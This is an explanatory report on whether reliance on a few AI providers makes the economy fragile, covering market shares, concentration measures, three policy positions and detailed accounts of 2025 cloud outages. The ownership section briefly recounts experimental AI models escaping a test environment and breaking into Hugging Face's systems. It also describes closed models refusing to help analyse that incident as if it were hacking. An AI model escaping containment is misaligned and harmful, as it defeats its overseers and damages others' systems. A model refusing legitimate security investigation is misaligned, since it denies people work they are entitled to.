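# Does reliance on a few AI providers make the economy fragile, and does running models locally help?

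## How organisations obtain AI models, and what systemic fragility means

Most organisations that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rent it. A provider develops an AI model, keeps it on machines the provider controls, and sells access to it over the internet. The customer's software sends a request, the model computes an answer, and the provider charges for the amount of text sent and received. This is called API access because requests go through an application programming interface (API), the agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. Three American companies receive most of what US businesses spend on API access, and all three depend on a small number of cloud companies, data centres and chip makers.

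The arrangement has raised fears that one technical fault, or one decision by a company or government, could stop work at thousands of organisations at once. A common proposal is that organisations should run models on their own machines. Whether the fear is justified and the proposal sound depends on who can interrupt an organisation's use of AI models, and on whether the alternatives would fail at the same time.

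AI use is widespread. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites two measures of it. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The payments company Ramp found from its customers' purchases that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. Neither measure distinguishes a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails from one that processes every insurance claim with a model, though only the second would be seriously disrupted if the model stopped working.

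### The layers beneath an AI service

Suppose an insurer's website has an assistant that answers questions about claims. The assistant is the application, and the insurer probably bought it. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey-based report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that US enterprises purchased 76% of their AI uses and built the rest. A few companies already dominate some application markets. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies together receive 70% of business spending on AI coding tools.

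The application passes the customer's question to a model. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model without its developer. Running it takes powerful computers, which a cloud company rents out over the internet. The computers are kept in a data centre, a building with the cooling, cabling and power supply to keep thousands of them running. They need electricity and specialised chips such as graphics processors. One company, Nvidia, designs over 80% of the graphics processors used for AI.

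*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), traces this chain and finds few suppliers at most of its links. Even power and fibre networks may be natural monopolies within a locality. Some companies also operate or invest at several links. Google designs chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own models. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the model developer Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner.

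The assistant needs all of these layers to work, so it stops working if any one of them fails. How many other assistants fail with it depends on the layer. A fault at the application vendor affects that vendor's customers. A fault at a cloud company can affect many vendors, including some that compete with each other, unless the cloud company can move the work to another of its data centres.

### Ways to obtain a model

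People often confuse where a model runs with whether its weights are public. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but many businesses use such models through another organisation's API. Self-hosting means that an organisation runs a model itself, on machines it owns or rents. Local deployment is the narrower case in which the organisation physically holds the machines.

| Way of obtaining the model | Machines it runs on | Who can interrupt it, besides power and network companies |
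|---|---|---|
| API access, direct from the provider | The provider's own, or a cloud company's | The provider, its cloud company, or a government with authority over either |
| API access through a cloud reseller | Usually the cloud company's | The cloud company, or the provider by ending the resale |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The hosting company's, or a cloud company's | The hosting company or its cloud company |
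| Self-hosting an open-weight model on rented machines | A cloud company's | The cloud company |
| Local deployment of an open-weight model | The organisation's own | No supplier from a distance, though the machines can still break |

ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration*, a guide for organisations that buy AI, counts price rises and changes to the terms of use as interruptions, along with breakdowns. A provider can impose either change without the customer's agreement. An outage usually ends within hours, but if new terms forbid a customer's line of business, the customer has to find another model. The guide warns that the instructions and tests written for the old model may then need redoing.

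Buying models through a reseller only partly reduces an organisation's dependence on a single provider. Microsoft's platform offered more than 11,000 models to over 80,000 customers in late 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Research*. A customer there can switch from one developer's model to another's under a single contract, which protects it against trouble at one developer but not against trouble at Microsoft.

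A customer using an open-weight model can change hosts and keep the same model, because companies such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together, which run these models for others, can all hold the same file. The developer cannot recall that file. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the American coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model and used Fireworks to run it during training. Cursor could continue without any Chinese company's permission, but it still depended on Fireworks to run the model.

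Many organisations still run computers on their own premises. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, said cloud and on-premises machines each handled 36% of all computing workloads in 2025. That figure includes payroll systems and databases as well as AI, so it shows only that many organisations still know how to run their own servers.

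### How concentrated the market is

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan warns that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' API usage in live products, excluding trials. The article recommends open-weight models as a remedy, and Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops them.

The 88% comes from Tully and colleagues' December 2025 report. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers that November, asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's application, and checked the result against published accounts where it could. It put Anthropic, in which it owns a stake, at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. These figures are estimates of spending based on reported usage.

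The figure covers only US enterprises. Menlo's spending totals exclude AI features inside existing software, so they may miss an accounting package that calls a model in the background. They also exclude fees paid to cloud and hosting companies for running models. Most importantly for fragility, a share of spending does not measure how many enterprises rely on one provider alone, or how many could move their work to another within hours.

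The figure is also out of date. Menlo published a new edition, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), on 3 November, based on a September survey of about 400 US decision-makers. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports the survey's shares of API spending as 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google, or 95% in total. The top two providers' combined share rose from 67% to 86% in a year.

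Spending shares overstate how much of the work runs on closed models. Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens that US enterprises used (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) but received only 4% of the spending. Price explains the gap. A million tokens cost about $0.13 on an open-weight model and $0.70 on a closed one. At those prices, 19 million tokens on open-weight models cost about $2.50 and 81 million on closed models cost about $57, so open-weight models receive about 4% of the total.

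Surveys differ on which provider leads. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked more narrowly which platform enterprises mainly use to build agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Of 162 enterprises surveyed in August 2026, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The same three companies keep appearing, but their ranking and their combined share, which ranges from 68% to 95%, depend on what is measured.

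This is not due to a lack of other sellers, at least on paper. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The brief also finds that a developer rarely keeps a place among the best models for their price for more than a few months.

The best current figures on cloud market share come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Using its data, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon received 26% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61%. *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) put their combined share at 61%, 62% and 63% in the same quarter of the three preceding years, so it has barely changed while the market grew from $68 billion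 a quarter to $168 billion. These figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. Anthropic is now listed as a cloud supplier in its own right, with 2%.

Competition authorities commonly condense such shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the sellers. It runs from near zero, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). For the model layer, using Menlo's 2026 shares:

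55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of the market can add at most 25 points. Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. ThinkTech estimated 2,900 to 3,100 for mid-2026, but showed no working and used an older threshold of 2,500. Both figures exceed both thresholds. The same calculation for the cloud layer gives about 1,360, which counts as moderately concentrated.

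### From concentration to fragility

The index is a tool for judging market power. It treats each seller as separate and ignores any dependencies they share.

If the oven breaks at one bakery in a town, the baker loses a day's takings and the customers go to another bakery. But if all twenty bakeries in the town buy flour from one mill and the mill stops, they all close at once. The town has no bread, and the school kitchen and the sandwich shop go short too. The same closures spread over twenty different days would have barely affected the town. The broken oven is therefore a risk to one firm, while the stopped mill is a risk to the system. The bakery market still scores only 500 on the index, because the index is calculated from the bakeries' equal 5% shares and does not reflect their shared supplier.

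Systemic fragility is the likelihood that one fault or decision disables many organisations at once, with damage beyond the sum of their separate losses. The idea comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, cite a standard definition of systemic risk from the study of bank runs, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They apply it to AI and distinguish the failure of one model that many applications depend on from the failure of several models together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Engineers call the second pattern common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason.

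The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, tying the term to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition can miss smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure. Their objection is surely right when the concern is fragility, because a modest model that checks payments at every bank in a country matters more than a highly capable one that nobody relies on.

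A market with many sellers can still be fragile if they all depend on the same supplier. The World Economic Forum article mentions the blight that struck US corn in 1970. Thousands of independent farmers grew that corn, but most of their seed carried the same genetic weakness. Similarly, forty-seven model developers would offer little safety if they all rented computing from the same cloud provider.

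Conversely, a concentrated market can be reliable. Jackson and Hogg remark that concentration "is not inherently problematic", though they mean that high profits can be a fair reward for invention. A dominant provider may run its model at several sites that share no power supply or control software, and test each update on a few customers first. Its customers may be able to wait a day, or they may have a fallback, a second way of keeping the service going, such as a clerk with a telephone. These all reduce fragility without lowering the concentration index.

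Even without shared causes of failure, concentration still matters because it affects how much spare capacity the remaining providers need when one fails. A second provider is a fallback only if it can serve everyone who switches to it at the same time. If Anthropic's service stopped and all its customers turned to OpenAI and Google, those two would go from 40% of the market to 95% on Menlo's shares, nearly two and a half times their normal load. (The shares measure spending, which is only a rough guide to computing load but is adequate for an order of magnitude.) In a market of ten equal sellers, the loss of one would add about 11% to the load of each of the others.

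## Three answers to the question

People who agree that a few companies supply most AI models still disagree about what to do. Advocates of ownership want organisations to have their own copies of the models they rely on. Advocates of supervised renting would keep the large providers and add backups, contracts and official oversight. Advocates of controlled access fear that freely available copies of the most capable models could do more harm than outages, so they would leave those models on their developers' machines.

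Many of them spoke up after June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for nearly three weeks. Many also work for companies that would gain if customers took their advice.

### Ownership

In the World Economic Forum article, Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection likens closed models to renting and open-weight models to owning. Michael Pelosi, who manages the Canadian business of the model developer Cohere, made a similar case at a Toronto festival in September 2026, as Dunham reported in *The case for keeping your AI options open* (2026). Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, followed in October with an essay called "Build or surrender", which Huxiu's *造，还是投降* (2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises. Their arguments fit together like this:

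1. A few suppliers serve almost everyone. Pelosi compares the customers to homeowners who can never do their own renovations and must always defer to "three or four professionals globally".
2. One fault or decision at such a supplier reaches all its customers. Kostanyan's examples are a flaw, a price change, an outage, a regulator's action and a change of policy.
3. Customers with API access cannot prevent this. Every model has an owner, Mensch argues, who can raise its price, limit its use or withdraw it.
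4. Nobody else can switch off weights that an organisation already holds. Pelosi defines sovereignty as having sole access "to the off switch".
5. Organisations that cannot afford to lose AI should therefore hold their own models.

Kostanyan cites the global IT outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024 to show how far one fault can spread. Kostanyan also describes an attack in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the records because their safety rules treated the investigation as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. An organisation can evidently lose the use of a rented model at a critical moment even when the service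 is running and has not been withdrawn.

Mensch contrasts AI with the internet, whose basic protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, belong to nobody, so no owner can charge more for them or switch them off. He also objects to the cost of relying on American cloud and software suppliers. By his count, European companies pay them more than €260 billion a year, which is more than the EU's annual budget. This objection would hold even if American services never failed.

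A much larger group of companies defends the right to hold weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and adds that customers do not want to be locked into one provider. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. Many of them would sell more if more organisations ran open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines, Fireworks and Baseten host the models, and Cohere, Mistral and Reflection develop them. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they are two of the three largest sellers of closed models.

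The signatories want customers to be free to run open-weight models wherever they like, but they don't go as far as telling them to buy their own machines. A bank running an open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud would have everything the letter asks for and still depend on Microsoft. Pelosi does not follow the argument to its conclusion either. Cohere also offers closed models for teams that would rather not think about legal liability, and Pelosi's answer to the risk is to avoid relying on just one type of model.

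Politicians apply the argument to countries. After the June withdrawal, Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Rennolds, in *'Wake-up call'*, collected these and other reactions from France, Britain and the Netherlands. Several of the reactions called for home-grown models.

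The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* was calmer in tone, though it said the "kill switch", a foreign power's ability to cut off a digital service, had now become real. It gave an earlier example from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order by President Trump. The council thought a long, large-scale cut-off of office software or cloud hosting was unlikely, but still wanted governments and companies to make controlling their dependencies a priority.

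Some university researchers agree. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, wants Europe to build and run its own models because American ones can be "shut off at any time". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing.

National ownership would not by itself give organisations the weights of the models they use. A French insurer that rents a model from Mistral is less exposed to US government orders, but Mistral could still raise the price or suffer an outage. The insurer would need to hold the weights itself to have the protection Kostanyan describes.

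Mensch thinks that holding someone else's weights is not enough. An organisation can run and audit another developer's open-weight model, but that developer decides which versions to publish, how capable they are and what the licence permits. The best open-weight models available to Europeans increasingly come from China. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mensch's warning that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up developing the most capable models. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the translation company DeepL, agreed, saying "We need our own models". Matthias Hein, a University of Tübingen researcher also quoted by The Decoder, warned against counting on companies to keep publishing weights at all.

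Mistral would obviously benefit from a European effort to build such models, but it can also lose from the spread of open weights. Huxiu reports that one of its customers had recently switched from Mistral's models to Chinese open-weight ones, running on European servers, and halved its costs.

### Supervised renting

Regulators, consultants and some academics share the worry about concentration but do not want to give up the large providers. Their case runs as follows:

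1. The most capable models come from a few companies, and others cannot soon match them. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, call building a European rival at the top level "simply impossible".
2. Specialists run and patch complex systems better than most of their customers could.
3. Shared suppliers nevertheless create a shared danger. Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".
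4. Customers can prepare fallbacks, regulators can make shared suppliers manage their risks, and governments can negotiate guarantees of access. None of this requires anyone to use a worse model.
5. Organisations should therefore keep renting from the large providers, with backups and supervision.

Ginis and colleagues give two reasons to think that others can't catch up with the leaders. The best models help develop their successors and attract the best researchers, so a lead tends to grow. Training a rival model also takes scarce chips, and a government that reserves its best models for its own citizens is unlikely to let foreigners buy the chips needed to copy them.

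The claim about specialists rests partly on what customers choose. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says many European firms stay with large American suppliers for their scale, performance, maturity and speed. The German software company SAP wrote in June 2026 that fully localised infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

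Concern about a shortage of skilled staff supports the same conclusion. The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium in which people from banks, technology companies and universities discuss AI in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record members' concern that too few people have the skills to operate and govern language models. A bank that ran its own model would have to compete for those people. The members speak for themselves, not for their employers, which include Amazon's cloud business, JP Morgan and HSBC.

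Britain already supervises some of the shared suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, a supplier that financial regulators oversee directly because many firms depend on it. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the British or European arms of Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators oversee only the resilience of the services they supply to UK financial firms. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

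The first list includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, so it covers the cloud layer better than the model layer. In April, before the Treasury had designated anyone, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, pressed for faster action. She said the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Her committee wanted the regime to cover major AI companies as well as cloud companies. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, notes that the Bank of England also expects important suppliers outside the regime to be resilient. UK Finance adds that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once.

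Supervisors can also look for problems that no single customer would notice. Members of the consortium distinguished an outage, whose effects could spread between firms within minutes, from errors that many firms' models make in the same way. Each bank might see only a few such errors, and the pattern might emerge only when someone compared the banks. A bank that ran its own model would still lack that comparison. However, the consortium's earlier discussions gave advocates of ownership some support. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' complaints that firms have limited control over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice.

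Businesses can build their own backups by spreading work among suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside several American and European ones, Raconteur reports, and Renault uses models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. Messer (2026) writes in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that 81% of enterprises use three or more families of models, up from 68%.

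A company that uses several models may still be unable to swap one for another. Stephen Messer, an entrepreneur who advises companies on AI, compares the problem to databases. Companies spent decades writing business rules in a language that only worked with Oracle's database, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting them. He advises companies to rent models but own the "harness", the software that connects a model to their data and tools, so that they can change models without rebuilding everything around them.

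Marc Warner, technology chief at the consulting firm Accenture and head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, that complete technological independence would be prohibitively expensive. In his view, businesses should instead work out which dependencies are critical and reduce those while alternatives mature. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

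Backups of this kind do not stop a foreign government from cutting off several suppliers at once, so some advocates turn to diplomacy. Ginis and colleagues propose that Europe "trade full sovereignty for mutual dependence". Europe would seek guaranteed access, models running on machines in Europe, joint safety testing and emergency procedures that do not abruptly exclude allies. It would have bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that make the most advanced chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted by The Decoder, proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backing them with credible threats over trade.

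Similar proposals predate the June withdrawal. Elham Tabassi's February 2026 report for the Brookings Institution, *Is AI sovereignty possible*, recommended "managed interdependence", in which countries reduce their risks through alliances and partnerships. Tabassi warned that national AI programmes can turn into protectionism or leave governments with investments that nobody uses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argued that no country can claim complete self-sufficiency in AI.

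Supervised renting also has commercial supporters. Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers. He considers a competitive European developer of top models unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in applications that run on purchased models (Cornelißen, *Mistral-Chef*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also leans towards using AI over building the most capable models. Accenture earns fees from helping companies adopt technology, regardless of who developed it.

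### Controlled access

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models at the time. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a statement in which Dario Amodei set out his objections.

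Amodei was answering a question about national security and did not compare the dangers of open weights with the damage from outages. For his argument to bear on whether organisations should hold their own models, it needs that comparison, which appears here as the fourth premise:

1. Once a developer releases weights, nobody can withdraw them.
2. Misuse controls work poorly on released weights. Amodei calls it "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage".
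3. Sufficiently capable models may help attackers more than defenders. Amodei's main example is biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case.
4. Outages and withdrawals usually end, but a dangerous model stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The lasting harm may therefore be the greater one.
5. Developers should therefore keep the most capable weights under controlled access unless testing shows that release is safe, even if this leaves customers exposed to interruptions.

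The second premise is that developers lose oversight of a model when people run it on their own machines. Under API access, a provider can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them and close the account. Someone running downloaded weights sends the developer no requests, so the developer can do none of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that AI companies already see attempted misuse in the usage data from their closed models.

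Amodei's conclusion is more conditional than the fifth premise might suggest. He opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He would use the tests to determine whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

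He also accepts part of the case for ownership. Open weights, he writes, widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers greater control. He disagrees with the signatories about safety. They argue that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in an open model, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks open release is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop and to help attackers more than defenders.

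Anthropic, the leading seller of API access in Menlo's latest survey, has a commercial interest in closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but says "that has never been my goal". His testing proposal would apply to Anthropic's own models, though developers that already test their models before release would find it easier to comply than newcomers would.

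Critics reply that control has dangers of its own. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Efforts to keep models from bad actors might also draw money and attention away from repairing the weak computer systems that make cyberattacks so damaging. Kostanyan accepts that nobody can recall released weights, but proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what attackers could already do. A model that only matches one already in circulation may add very little.

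### Where the answers conflict

An organisation could take some advice from all three camps. A hospital might rent the best available model for everyday work, keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines for emergencies, and support mandatory testing of powerful models before release. Open weights can also appeal to both sides of the sovereignty debate, since some people who consider complete digital sovereignty unrealistic also call for greater use of open technologies (House of Lords Library, 2026).

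The conflict becomes sharper if the hospital's emergency model has to be as capable as the one it rents. Advocates of ownership would then want the strongest weights to be public, and advocates of controlled access would object. Both sides rely on the fact that nobody can recall a copy, which protects a criminal as much as it protects the hospital from a provider's change of mind.

The disagreement between ownership and supervised renting is mainly about how suppliers fail. If Google's service keeps running when Anthropic's stops, and has room for the extra customers, the hospital can rent from both and let specialists run the machines. If the two services tend to stop together, a second contract protects the hospital much less. Which answer is best therefore depends on five factual claims, and for each claim, the three positions depend on different things being true.

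| Disputed claim | What ownership needs | What supervised renting needs | What controlled access needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI services fail together | True often enough that a second rented service is a poor fallback | Rare, or preventable through supervision | Nothing either way, though frequent joint failures would make keeping weights closed more costly |
| Self-hosting escapes withdrawal | True | Contracts, diplomacy and rival suppliers give enough protection without it | True of released copies, which is why release is dangerous |
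| Locally run models make different errors from rented ones | True, if the aim is to avoid common mistakes as well as outages | Customers or regulators can detect common errors in the models that firms rent | Nothing either way |
| Local models are good enough | True at least for work that cannot stop | Rented models are enough better for everyday work to justify the dependence | Models that are safe to release are good enough for emergencies |
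| Losing oversight of weights matters | The added harm is small or manageable | Nothing either way, though serious harm would be a further reason to rent | The harm is serious enough to outweigh the damage from outages and withdrawals |

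## Do rival AI services fail together?

Rival AI services can fail at the same time because they depend on the same supplier, because one service's customers switch to another and overload it, or by chance. A customer can guard against a shared supplier's failure by choosing a rival that doesn't use that supplier, but the rival could still be overloaded.

Three cloud outages in 2025 are unusually well documented because the companies responsible published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Much less is public about the morning of 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble at once.

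### How Google's fault reached Cloudflare

Every request to Google's cloud passes through a system called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not used up its quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers installed it one region at a time so that any defect would show up in one place first. But the new code ran only when a quota policy required it, and no policy did at the time, so the code was not tested during the rollout.

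On 12 June an automated update added a policy with some blank fields, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so the service crashed, restarted and crashed again worldwide. This account comes from Google's incident report, reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a customer whose online checkouts were affected.

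Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google could not post a public notice for the first hour because the outage had also disabled its status page. Google (2025) listed the Vertex Gemini API, through which businesses use its Gemini models, among dozens of affected products.

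Cloudflare staff noticed failures of their own three minutes after the start time Google gave. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery, and the company also sells computing. Many of its products read their settings from a store called Workers KV, according to Hartman and Desai (2025) in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*. Cloudflare had designed the store to run independently at each of its locations, but the master copy of the data sat in one central place, partly on another company's cloud. Hartman and Desai do not name that company, but CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies it as Google.

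About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and the outage lasted two hours and 28 minutes. It came at a bad time for Cloudflare, which had recently dropped one storage provider while rebuilding the system and had not yet replaced it.

Two of the products that failed were AI services. Workers AI runs models for customers on Cloudflare's own machines, and every request to it failed because it could not fetch the information it needed to route them. AI Gateway passes a business's requests on to model providers, and its error rate peaked at 97%. A business that rented Gemini from Google and kept a model at Cloudflare as its fallback could have lost both. If it used AI Gateway to switch between providers, it could also have lost the ability to switch.

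This was a common-cause failure affecting two companies that compete in cloud computing, and few of Cloudflare's customers could have foreseen it. Hartman and Desai promised to remove the dependence on any single storage provider. Cloudflare has since rebuilt the store, as Robinson and Trautmann describe in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*.

### How a missing address disabled Amazon's Virginia region

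Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions. Its Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, stopped working properly just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025. The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database that customers rent and that many of Amazon's own services use to keep track of their work.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. One piece of Amazon's software regularly writes a new list of addresses for the directory. Three identical copies of a second program, the Enactor, publish the lists. Amazon runs three so that publishing can continue if one breaks. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) sets out how two of them interfered with each other:

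1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays before it could finish publishing.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor published a much newer list and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally published its list, which was now badly out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that list because of its age. DynamoDB was left with no address at all, and the software could not repair the entry.

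Engineers restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours. The outage lasted another twelve hours because other systems had fallen behind and could not catch up. One of these registers the physical servers on which Amazon starts new virtual machines. Its registrations had lapsed during the outage, and renewing them all took so long that renewals expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

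New machines then started without working network connections, because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. Automatic health checks failed on these machines, and the checking system became overloaded. It began to take healthy capacity out of service, which left some applications with too few machines for their traffic. Engineers had to turn off this safety feature to recover. Amazon says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the firm's own network monitoring, put the duration at over 15 hours.

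Some customers in regions outside Virginia could not sign in to manage their systems, because part of the sign-in process ran through us-east-1. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), a note for the advisory firm Info-Tech, lists ChatGPT among the disrupted services, along with Slack and Snapchat.

However, virtual machines already running in Virginia kept working. Google likewise reported in June that its outage had not affected existing rented machines. So even without local deployment, an organisation self-hosting a model on such a machine could have continued through either outage, provided that its software did not call one of the broken services and it did not need to start another machine.

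### A bad file on every Cloudflare machine

Cloudflare had an outage of its own in November that was worse than the one in June. The company scores visits to its customers' websites by how likely they are to come from automated programs, or bots. The scoring software reads a file listing the traits to look for. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so that it can respond quickly to new attacks.

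At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The database then returned duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The software that handles web traffic could load only a fixed number of traits, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare (2025) reports that most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 and all systems were normal by 17:06. People had trouble reaching services including ChatGPT and Claude, whose websites both sat behind Cloudflare.

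Cloudflare's machines are spread across the world so that a fire or power cut in one city does little harm, but that gave no protection here because they all received the same file within minutes. Google's blank policy had spread in the same way in June. In both cases the harmful change was data that the company sent everywhere at once, without the gradual rollout that Google, at least, had used for its software.

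The engineers took hours to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. This pattern made the staff suspect an attack, as did the failure of Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosted and which did not depend on Cloudflare. The two failures were unrelated, but engineers with full access to their own systems had mistaken them for one, which is a reason for caution about what happened the following September.

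### The morning of 3 September 2026

According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the three companies gave three different explanations. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was seven hours ahead of California, the sequence was as follows:

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 or 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
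| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 or 14:58 | Fix in place at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Claude and Grok had problems at the same time for about two and three-quarter hours, and ChatGPT also had problems for at least 34 minutes of that period. The failures affected only some users and models. By 15:25, for instance, Anthropic reported that only two of its models still had raised error rates.

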